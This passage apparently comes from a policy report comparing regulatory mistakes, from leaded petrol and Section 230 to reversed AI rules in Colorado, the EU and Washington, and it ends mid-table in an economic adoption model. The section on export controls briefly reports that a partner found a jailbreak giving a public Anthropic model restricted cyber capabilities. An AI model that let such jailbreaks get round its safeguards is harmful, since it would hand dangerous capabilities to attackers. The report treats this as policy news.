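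Federal limits on lead in petrol began only in the 1970s. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so car makers now needed unleaded fuel. The US ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points because of leaded petrol, or about 2.6 each.

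Leaded petrol is the clearest avoidable mistake of the six. Officials in 1926 could not have known the size of this harm, but they knew that the study was too short to find it, and a longer one would have cost very little compared with what was at stake.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, whereas CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous. Nobody then had reason to suspect that they would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments later had cause to regret allowing CFCs, but they could not have avoided the mistake.

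Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the first serious warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, uses CFCs and leaded petrol as examples of successful switching. The alternatives to both cost more at the time, and regulation encouraged research that improved them before it required anyone to adopt them. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the cost of protecting the ozone layer up to 2060 at 235 billion dollars and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at 459 billion. It counted about 330,000 avoided deaths from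 skin cancer separately.

Phasing out CFCs created a new problem because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase those down too. The ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s, because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary ("light") water to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Others use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines because it needed a compact reactor. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* calls this the fastest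 approach, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running in less than four years.

Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that this early start decided which reactor type won. Reactor builders learn from each plant, so every order makes the next plant of the same type more attractive, and a possibly inferior design can come to dominate. Cowan notes that engineers considered light water inferior to other reactor types. Gans, following Cowan, adds that heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

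Buyers had little chance to compare the designs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) explains that these low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a plant would cost, and many then ordered plants without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before real construction and running costs were available. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their initial estimates.

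It is hard to tell how much of this money a different design would have saved. Britain chose gas-cooled reactors, and its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983. The overruns may therefore have come more from building large reactors in a hurry than from the light-water design. Gans attributes the end of new American construction to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then.

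Nobody has corrected the choice of design, and light-water reactors make up an even larger share of the plants now under construction. The Navy's decision was reasonable for submarines. The avoidable mistake came in the 1960s, when utilities ordered dozens of large plants before they had any cost figures from the first ones.

### The European tax preference for diesel

Many European governments have long taxed diesel less than petrol, at first largely to help hauliers. Germany charges 47 cents a litre on diesel and 65 on petrol. From the 1990s governments also saw diesel as good for the climate, because a diesel car uses less fuel per kilometre. About one new car in seven in western Europe ran on diesel in 1990, and more than half did in 2011.

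The climate argument supports diesel cars but not a lower tax per litre of diesel. A litre of diesel releases roughly 2.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a litre of petrol about 2.35, so the German rates come to about 18 cents per kilogram of carbon dioxide for diesel and 28 for petrol. Drivers who use less fuel pay less tax even without a special rate.

The health risk was also known. An official British expert group warned in 1993 that more diesel cars would worsen city air. The European standard of 2005 still let a new diesel car emit 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, compared with 0.08 for a petrol car, and many diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

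Germany's environment agency estimated that the country's lower tax rate on diesel lost about 8.2 billion euros in revenue in 2018. It is harder to tell how much harm to health the lower rate caused. Anenberg and colleagues estimated in 2017 that diesel emissions above the official limits caused about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015, but that figure includes lorries and buses, covers countries with no such tax preference, and partly reflects cheating by manufacturers.

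Economists also disagree about how much the lower tax on diesel increased its use. Britain taxed petrol and diesel at the same rate, yet about half of its new cars ran on diesel in the early 2010s. Better engines, lenient emission limits and car taxes based on carbon dioxide also contributed to the trend, and the lower fuel tax probably strengthened it.

Diesel's share of new cars in the European Union fell to about 12 per cent in 2024, after US regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating in 2015 and cities began to restrict older diesels. Fuel taxes have changed much less. The European Commission proposed in 2011 to tax fuels by their energy and carbon content, but EU tax laws need every member state's consent, and the Commission withdrew the plan in 2015. France was raising its diesel tax towards the petrol rate until the "yellow vest" protests of 2018 made the government cancel the next increase.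 Governments could have avoided much of the damage by holding diesel cars to the petrol limits and testing them on the road.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for damage. The FAA took comfort from a survey in which 73 per cent of residents said they could live with the booms, but people were not getting used to the noise. That share had fallen from 91 per cent during the trial, while the share who felt more than a little annoyed had risen from 37 to 56 per cent.

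Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the technology for monitoring booms was poor. The agency said at the time that it objected to the boom, not the speed, and it provided a procedure for test flights in case engineers found a way to fly at supersonic speed without the boom.

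Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, blame the ban on supersonic flight for the absence of a supersonic industry and propose replacing it with a noise limit. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* adds that the ban removed the incentive to build quieter jets, since even a silent one could not have legally flown at supersonic speed. It also notes that the law behind the ban directed the FAA to "control and abate" booms, not eliminate them. Dourado observes in *Congress should legalize supersonic flight* (Center for Growth and Opportunity) that airliners now fly slower than the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

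However, the ban never applied to flights over the open ocean, and supersonic travel did poorly there too. Concorde's tickets cost several times a first-class fare and most of its flights were half empty, according to Digi24's *Concorde nu a fost sfârșitul supersonicelor*. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, which favours supersonic travel, reports that no established manufacturer would build an engine for the American start-up Boom and that Boeing and Airbus are staying out of the market. A larger market over land might have paid for a cheaper second generation, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what the ban cost. The FAA estimates only the paperwork savings from repeal, about 2.4 million dollars.

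The FAA considered noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed them in 1990 and withdrew the proposal in 1994. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The FAA didn't publish a proposal until 2 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* recounts, and it hopes to finish the rules by mid-2027. The rules would let aircraft fly at any speed if the boom's pressure on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of Concorde's.

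Popular Science objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before any community has tried the new aircraft. NASA had flown its quiet X-59 more than 40 times by late October 2026 but had not yet tested how people on the ground react, according to The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*. However, the FAA's limit allows only flights whose boom bends back up before it reaches the ground, leaving a low rumble that NASA compares to street noise. The objection would be stronger if the limit allowed quieter booms to reach the ground.

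The ban was a reasonable decision in 1973. Keeping a speed limit for half a century looks more like an avoidable mistake, because the agency had said from the start that speed was not the problem.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing was safer from lawsuits, which gave companies a reason to stop removing harmful material. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230. Under that law, a website is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users write, and it may remove posts without losing this protection. Federal criminal law and copyright still apply.

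About 40 million people used the internet at the time, and Congress could not have foreseen social networks that select what billions of people see. Courts soon read the law broadly. Women whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage, a classified advertising site, when they were girls sued the site, and in 2016 a federal appeals court relied on the law to dismiss their lawsuit.

Jeff Kosseff titled his 2019 history of Section 230 *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, after the law's central provision. Section 230 is a large part of the 1990s policy that Thierer and colleagues hold up as a model for AI. Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes argued in 2017 that courts had interpreted the law too broadly, and they proposed protecting only websites that take reasonable steps against illegal use.

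The consulting firm NERA estimated in 2017 that weaker protection would cost the US economy $44 billion and 425,000 jobs a year. A trade association of internet companies paid for the study. No comparable total exists for the harm done by posts that a stricter law would have prevented, partly because nobody knows which posts those are or how many lawful ones the law would also have removed.

Congress first narrowed the protection substantially in 2018, when it added an exception for sex trafficking. The classified advertising site Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk lawsuits, and congressional auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the criminal offence created by the 2018 law only once. The correction may therefore have removed more lawful activity than crime. Whether the original law was a mistake depends on how much it contributed to the internet's growth, which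 the evidence does not settle.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Decision | Known at the time | Published cost estimate | Correction | Avoidable mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | US declines to ban it, 1926 | Lead is poisonous; study too short | 824 million IQ points in the US | About 50 years to first federal limits, 70 to US ban | Yes |
| CFCs | Free use from about 1930 | No known danger until 1974 | 235 billion dollars to correct | 13 years from warning to treaty | No, apart from some delay after 1974 |
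| Light-water reactors | US adapts a naval design, 1950s | Real costs unknown | Plants cost three times the estimates; share due to design unknown | None | Partly: mass orders came too early |
| Diesel preference | Lower fuel tax, for decades | Harm to city air, by 1993 | 8.2 billion euros of German revenue in 2018 | Sales fell after 2015; much of the tax gap remains | Partly: lenient limits and tests |
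| Supersonic ban | Speed limit over US land, 1973 | No acceptable boom level | No reliable total | 52 years to the repeal order; rule still pending in late 2026 | Not in 1973; probably later |
| Section 230 | Protection for websites, 1996 | Court ruling discouraged moderation | 44 billion dollars a year if weakened (industry-funded) | 22 years to first major narrowing | Disputed |

### Why remembered cases can mislead

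These six cases are well known because something went wrong or because people still argue about them, so they cannot show how often governments make mistakes. Suppose governments permit 1,000 new chemicals, of which 10 turn out to be harmful, and scientists had warned about all 10. A history of those 10 would make ignoring a warning look foolish. But if scientists had also warned about 99 of the 990 harmless chemicals, only 10 of the 109 warnings, or about 9 per cent, would have been right. To learn how often warnings are right, a researcher has to list all the decisions of one type before looking at how they turned out.

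People also choose precedents that suit them, such as leaded petrol if they fear late rules or supersonic flight if they fear early ones. Even an impartial comparison of six cases can't separate the causes, because the cases differ in many ways. The cases are more useful for showing how attempts to correct a policy can stall.

### Why some corrections were quicker than others

Having a substitute makes it easier to abandon a harmful technology, but doesn't guarantee that it will happen quickly. Chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs and sell them to the same customers, so a ban did not destroy their business. Leaded petrol had a possible substitute from the beginning and still lasted for decades. Alternatives to light-water reactors fell further behind each year because nearly all the experience gained was with light-water designs. Gans concludes from such cases that when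 one technology is ahead, switching away from it can be costly once harm appears, and he builds a model of two research paths on this idea.

Correction also came sooner when people could measure the harm. Satellites and ground stations tracked the ozone layer, and blood tests of Americans in the late 1970s showed lead levels falling along with the use of leaded petrol. Nobody can measure the harm from Section 230 this way, because that would require comparing today's internet with one that had developed without the law.

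A rule is also harder to reverse when more people gain from it. A handful of companies made most CFCs, whereas millions of drivers and thousands of hauliers had bought diesel vehicles because the fuel was cheap. But the supersonic ban lasted because it had stopped an industry from forming, so for decades few companies had much to gain from lobbying against it. A rule that prevents a new kind of AI product could last for the same reason.

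These timescales do not carry over to AI. Thirteen years was quick for CFCs, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a regulator that took 13 years would be correcting a product that was no longer in use. Frequent replacement could also make some mistakes easier to correct, because a company can build a new safety feature into its next model, whereas a new safety feature in cars spreads only as people replace their old ones. This helps less with data centres and power plants, which last for decades, or with a model whose weights people have already copied.

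## What the AI rules already reversed or rewritten show

Governments have changed their minds about AI rules much faster than they did about leaded petrol or supersonic flight. Colorado replaced its main AI law within two years, and the European Union postponed a central part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply. Both acted before anyone had to comply with the original rules, so nobody could measure what those rules would have cost or what harm they would have prevented. The reversals are therefore better evidence of how legislators write AI laws than of how the laws work.

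| Measure | Adopted | Changed | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI safety | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | It held back innovation |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | 17 May 2024 | Replaced 14 May 2026 | It was too complex and burdensome |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | June 2024 | Postponed July 2026 | Standards and authorities were not ready |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | Officials had reviewed the models, and the company accepted conditions |

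A reversal can mean that the original rule was an avoidable mistake, that circumstances changed, or that opponents had enough influence to get rid of a sound rule. More than one of these can be true of the same law.

### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. Legislators wanted to prevent software from discriminating when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law required developers and deployers (the organisations that use an AI system to make decisions about people) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the effects of each system every year.

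Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill but objected to its "complex compliance regime". Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes him asking legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in 2026. They had passed it on the last day of their session, and the state's technology association called the process "rushed" in a letter seen by The Colorado Sun (2024). The association also complained that companies had had very little chance to test the bill.

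School districts and technology companies found the law too burdensome, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026), and in autumn 2025 Polis set up a working group to recommend changes. This led to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the yearly assessments and a duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that it also drops a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised safety framework and fixed the problems they found. Companies may still test their systems, but testing no longer helps them qualify for a defence under the statute.

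The remaining provisions mostly give individuals rights. A deployer must tell people that it uses AI in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and AI's role in it within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its limitations are.

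This helps people who already suspect that software has treated them badly. Michelle Daily told a legislative committee that she applied for scientific writing jobs at 60 and never got an interview. She said a career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her, and she thought the new law would have helped her.

It does less about discrimination that no single applicant can see. Suppose an employer's software rejects 30 per cent of applicants under 50 and 45 per cent of older ones. A rejected 60-year-old can learn that software ranked her, but her notice won't show the difference between the two groups, which the yearly assessment that legislators removed could have revealed.

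The new statute confirms that developers and deployers can still be liable under state anti-discrimination law, divides liability between them according to fault, and voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

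PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as an improvement because it focuses on what AI systems do to people instead of on the technology. Jones Walker considers Colorado the clearest case of governments retreating from AI regulation. Each description fits part of the law, which defines individuals' rights more precisely but abandons most of the effort to prevent discrimination in advance.

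Passing Colorado's 2024 AI law as written was an avoidable mistake, even if its aim was sound, because the governor identified its main fault on the day he signed it. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time. Waiting a year would have delayed protection, but the 2024 law never protected anyone.

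Legislators also replaced the law while it was being challenged in court. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued the attorney general on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. On 27 April the court, with the attorney general's agreement, barred him from enforcing the law or any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators passed the replacement about two weeks after that order.

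Industry pressure certainly contributed to the rewrite, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cites both it and the lawsuit as reasons. But civil liberties and disability groups also spent six months negotiating the new text, which passed by 91 votes to 7. The groups' consent is good evidence that the old law had faults, but weaker evidence that the new one is better for the people they represent, because a group will accept a modest law when it expects a court to block a stronger one.

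The replacement may not last either. Colorado adopted the detailed rules in late November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to challenge them, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve more months before the rules apply. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has never published an estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but its complaint is reasonable after two and a half years of argument over whether the rules cost too much.

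### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used to screen job applicants, assess credit applicants or help the police. Providers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

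The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the amendments appeared in July 2026. The Act had required the Commission to publish them by February. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply in August without final guidance on whether the duties applied to them.

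Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman said publicly that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one. The missing standards were a real problem, but they were already late when the spokesman ruled out a pause, so political pressure probably affected the timing.

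Civil society groups called the wider package of digital reforms a rollback of rights, and the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay. The delay has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design. Another 16 months means more systems will be exempt. Someone wrongly refused credit by one of these systems in 2029 may still have less protection as a result.

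Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission and later left, has said that the Act may have set the bar too high. He was criticizing the duties themselves, whereas the Omnibus mostly changed their dates. The Omnibus also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on marketing or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. National Law Review warns companies not to read the amendments as a general pause.

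Lawmakers made an avoidable mistake by setting a fixed start date for duties that depended on standards nobody had written yet. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once the standards and guidance were available, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates again. Companies can plan for fixed dates, but the same problem will return if the standards are late again.

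Repeated delays also make companies take the next deadline less seriously, even if the government intends to enforce it. A firm that prepared early for Colorado's yearly assessments or the EU's August deadline spent money before it needed to, unlike rivals that waited, and some of the Colorado spending went to duties that no longer exist.

### Washington's orders and Virginia's delay

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest AI models tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later he issued an order calling such policies barriers to American innovation. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 election platform, so the election explains the reversal better than new evidence about the order's effects does.

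Congress had not agreed to stop states from regulating AI, so in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The order also threatened to withhold money for broadband networks from states with such laws. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), although the Justice Department had asked to join xAI's lawsuit in Colorado. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

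Joseph Dunne argues in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the order still succeeded in rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order may have added pressure in Colorado, but the state would probably have rewritten its law anyway. The governor had asked for changes 19 months before the order, and his working group had also begun before it.

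The effect is clearer in Virginia. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the legislature's joint technology committee, said the threat to broadband money had stopped legislators from regulating AI in 2026. He now promises a law in 2027 covering chatbots, children's safety online and privacy, according to WVTF's *Delegate*, a public radio report. By August 2026 the federal government had approved all the projects in the broadband programme, so it had less to withhold. Hayes said legislators could not act out of fear of Washington, but did not give the approvals as his reason for going ahead.

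Virginia postponed regulation because of a threat, although no one had shown that its plans were bad. The delay could have been useful if legislators had spent the year learning how to write a better law. However, the legislature's research commission reported that its bill-drafting office has "limited technology law expertise" and suggested that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than developing that expertise in-house. A state with limited expertise may repeat Colorado's mistake.

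### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the US government's first major use of export controls on AI models rather than chips. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that a trusted partner of the government, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak supposedly gave the public model, Fable, the cyber capabilities of the more restricted Mythos.

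Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government's letter gave no details and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and outsiders could not check either account because the government had offered its evidence only verbally.

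On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, under the conditions in the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards for releasing future models.

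Lifting the order does not show that imposing it was a mistake. If officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the jailbreak was dangerous and needed 18 days to find out, a temporary stop might have been sensible, even though they would probably find no danger. If they could have found out within a day by testing the technique on other models, as Anthropic's account implies, the order was an avoidable mistake. The government published too little to tell which was the case.

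The episode changed what some companies wanted. Technology executives had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, hoping he would leave AI alone. By late June, executives at leading AI companies were telling Politico that his case-by-case interventions did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, and that they wanted formal rules (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

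Before the election, these executives were comparing a statute with no rules at all. By June 2026 they were comparing it with sudden orders that they could neither predict nor easily appeal. They could therefore have come to prefer a statute without becoming more worried about AI. Their change of mind shows that removing a rule may not leave companies unregulated for long. It does not prove that revoking Biden's order was a mistake, and a duty to report test results would not have given officials a procedure for stopping a model.

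### The state frontier laws that have survived

Some state laws avoided the same trouble. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal version.

| Law | Signed | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
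| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Adopt safety protocols, have an independent auditor check compliance with them | Audits not yet under way in December 2026 |

These laws also grew out of a failed bill, California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's governor had her state's bill amended to bring it closer to the law California later passed. Correcting a bill by veto is cheap because companies have not yet spent money on complying with it.

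California's law concerns only "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. It applies to a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's first law covered every employer, bank and school district that used AI for important decisions. The large developers also had less to object to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law turns practices they already claimed to follow into legal duties.

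That makes the laws easier to keep but limits what they can achieve. A legal duty stops a company from quietly abandoning its safety promises when a rival gets ahead, but the company largely decides what its framework contains. Illinois requires an auditor, which Dunne says no other state does, but the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own policies, so a developer with weak policies could pass.

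Opinions on the three laws differ sharply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the duty to publish a safety framework as the centre of an emerging consensus. The R Street Institute lists New York's law among the ten worst state AI policies, along with Colorado's 2024 law. By December 2026, California's law had been in force for less than a year, New York's had not yet taken effect and the Illinois audits had not begun, so there is little evidence yet for either view.

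### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think the laws Congress never passed were a larger mistake than the choice of one AI rule over another. They borrow the idea of "technical debt" from programming, where shortcuts taken to finish on time leave badly organised code that makes every later feature harder to add. Governments build up regulatory debt when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology.

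The history of these rules starts with computerised records. In 1973 a government committee proposed that nobody should keep secret databases and that people should be able to see and correct their own records. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies in 1974 but not to companies. It later passed narrow privacy laws in response to particular scandals. In 1988, for example, it passed one on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. AI companies now train their models on data that no general American privacy law protects. Colorado's new right to correct the data behind a decision is close to what the committee proposed in 1973.

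The June order, for example, relied on export law, which lets the government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. But the concern was that someone could get around Fable's safeguards, and an American could do that as easily as a foreigner. Officials used export law because it was a power they had, and Anthropic cut off its American customers as well to comply. A law written for AI could have let officials restrict the dangerous capability, explain their evidence and set a date for review.

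Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with power over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that a self-regulatory body would be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That organisation depends on federal securities law and a government agency that supervises it, and AI has no comparable law or agency.

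Colorado is an awkward case for Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument. Its first law was written specifically for AI, yet it was the one legislators abandoned before it took effect. Ramzanali and Lenhart could reply that the state had no agency with the expertise to make the law workable, and the budget for 0.4 of an employee supports that reply. But a comprehensive law can also become outdated, as the EU's 2021 draft did when generative AI arrived. Adam Thierer and others who prefer to rely on existing laws would add that an agency with such wide powers could make larger mistakes than a patchwork of narrow laws would allow.

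Ward Cunningham, who coined the term "technical debt", thought some of it worthwhile because having a working product today can be worth untidy code tomorrow. A government may likewise have good reason to use an old law while it learns what a new one needs. The case for writing a new law now is strongest for problems that have stayed the same for decades, such as companies' use of personal data, because legislators are unlikely to learn much more by waiting. It is weaker for frontier models, whose risks have changed within a year or two.

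### Why reversal is a poor test of a rule

The reversals in Colorado and Brussels do not prove that the rules were bad, though people who oppose AI regulation may cite them as proof. Suppose a state passes 100 AI rules, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Opponents get half of the bad rules repealed, but also a fifth of the good ones, because even a good rule costs somebody money. Of the 26 repealed rules, 16 were good and 10 were bad, even though a bad rule was more than twice as likely to be repealed.

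In the same example, 10 of the 74 surviving rules are bad. A bad rule can survive because the people it harms don't know it harms them, such as patients who die because a drug was never invented. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* predicts this will happen in Nevada and Illinois, which have effectively banned AI mental health care despite a shortage of therapists. It claims the bans endanger lives. Nobody has counted the people who went without help or the people a bad chatbot would have harmed, so the bans could last a long time whether or not they are mistakes.

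A rule that does almost nothing can also survive, because no company finds it worth fighting. If California's law prevents no serious incidents, few developers will campaign for its repeal, and legislators may wrongly believe they have dealt with the problem.

The reasons for a reversal are more informative than the reversal itself. The EU could point to unfinished standards, which anyone can check. Polis had stated his objection to Colorado's law two years before he signed its replacement, so he did not invent it to please xAI. Trump's first-day revocation resulted from an election and Virginia's delay from a threat, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the rules would have worked.

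Better evidence has to come from rules that take effect. Starting in 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators each January how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. That duty and the 60-day grace period both expire on 1 January 2030, so legislators will receive only two reports. These will show how often the attorney general acted, but not how many people were turned down by biased software.

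## Deciding how fast development and adoption should go

By the time Colorado's two reports arrive, AI companies will have released several more generations of models. A government that wants to slow AI down or speed it up usually has to decide before it has such evidence. It can wait for more evidence, but people go without whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. Economists have built models of when waiting is worth it.

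Some of these models are about how quickly schools, hospitals and firms adopt existing AI, and others are about how quickly laboratories develop more capable AI. A government has much more control over adoption at home than over development worldwide.

### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the sectors that can go back to the old technology do so, while the rest go on causing damage. They give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

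Society learns about the risk of a disaster by waiting. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one does, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come falls to 8.4 per cent, and after 40 years to 3.3 per cent.

A sector should switch once the extra output it gains in a year exceeds the loss it can expect from taking the risk that year. To get the expected loss, multiply the cost of being stuck with a harmful technology by the chance that the disaster strikes that year and the sector cannot switch back. Sectors differ in how much damage they would do, so the safest should go first. A sector should use the new technology only if its damage, as a multiple of the new technology's output, is below a threshold L:

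L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − g_O)]

- α is how well the new technology suits the sector (1 in the example below).
- r is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people value future output less than present output.
- g_N and g_O are the yearly growth rates of the new and the old technology.
- μ is the current probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one.
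- η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back.

The threshold rises as the new technology pulls ahead and as people become less worried about a disaster.

### Forty years or twelve

In the authors' example, the discount rate is 4 per cent, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and half of all uses are irreversible. The two technologies are equally good at the start, and damage ranges evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The formula then gives these figures for two possible growth rates of the new technology:

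| Years without a disaster | Probability of a disaster | Best adoption at 2.6% growth | Best adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
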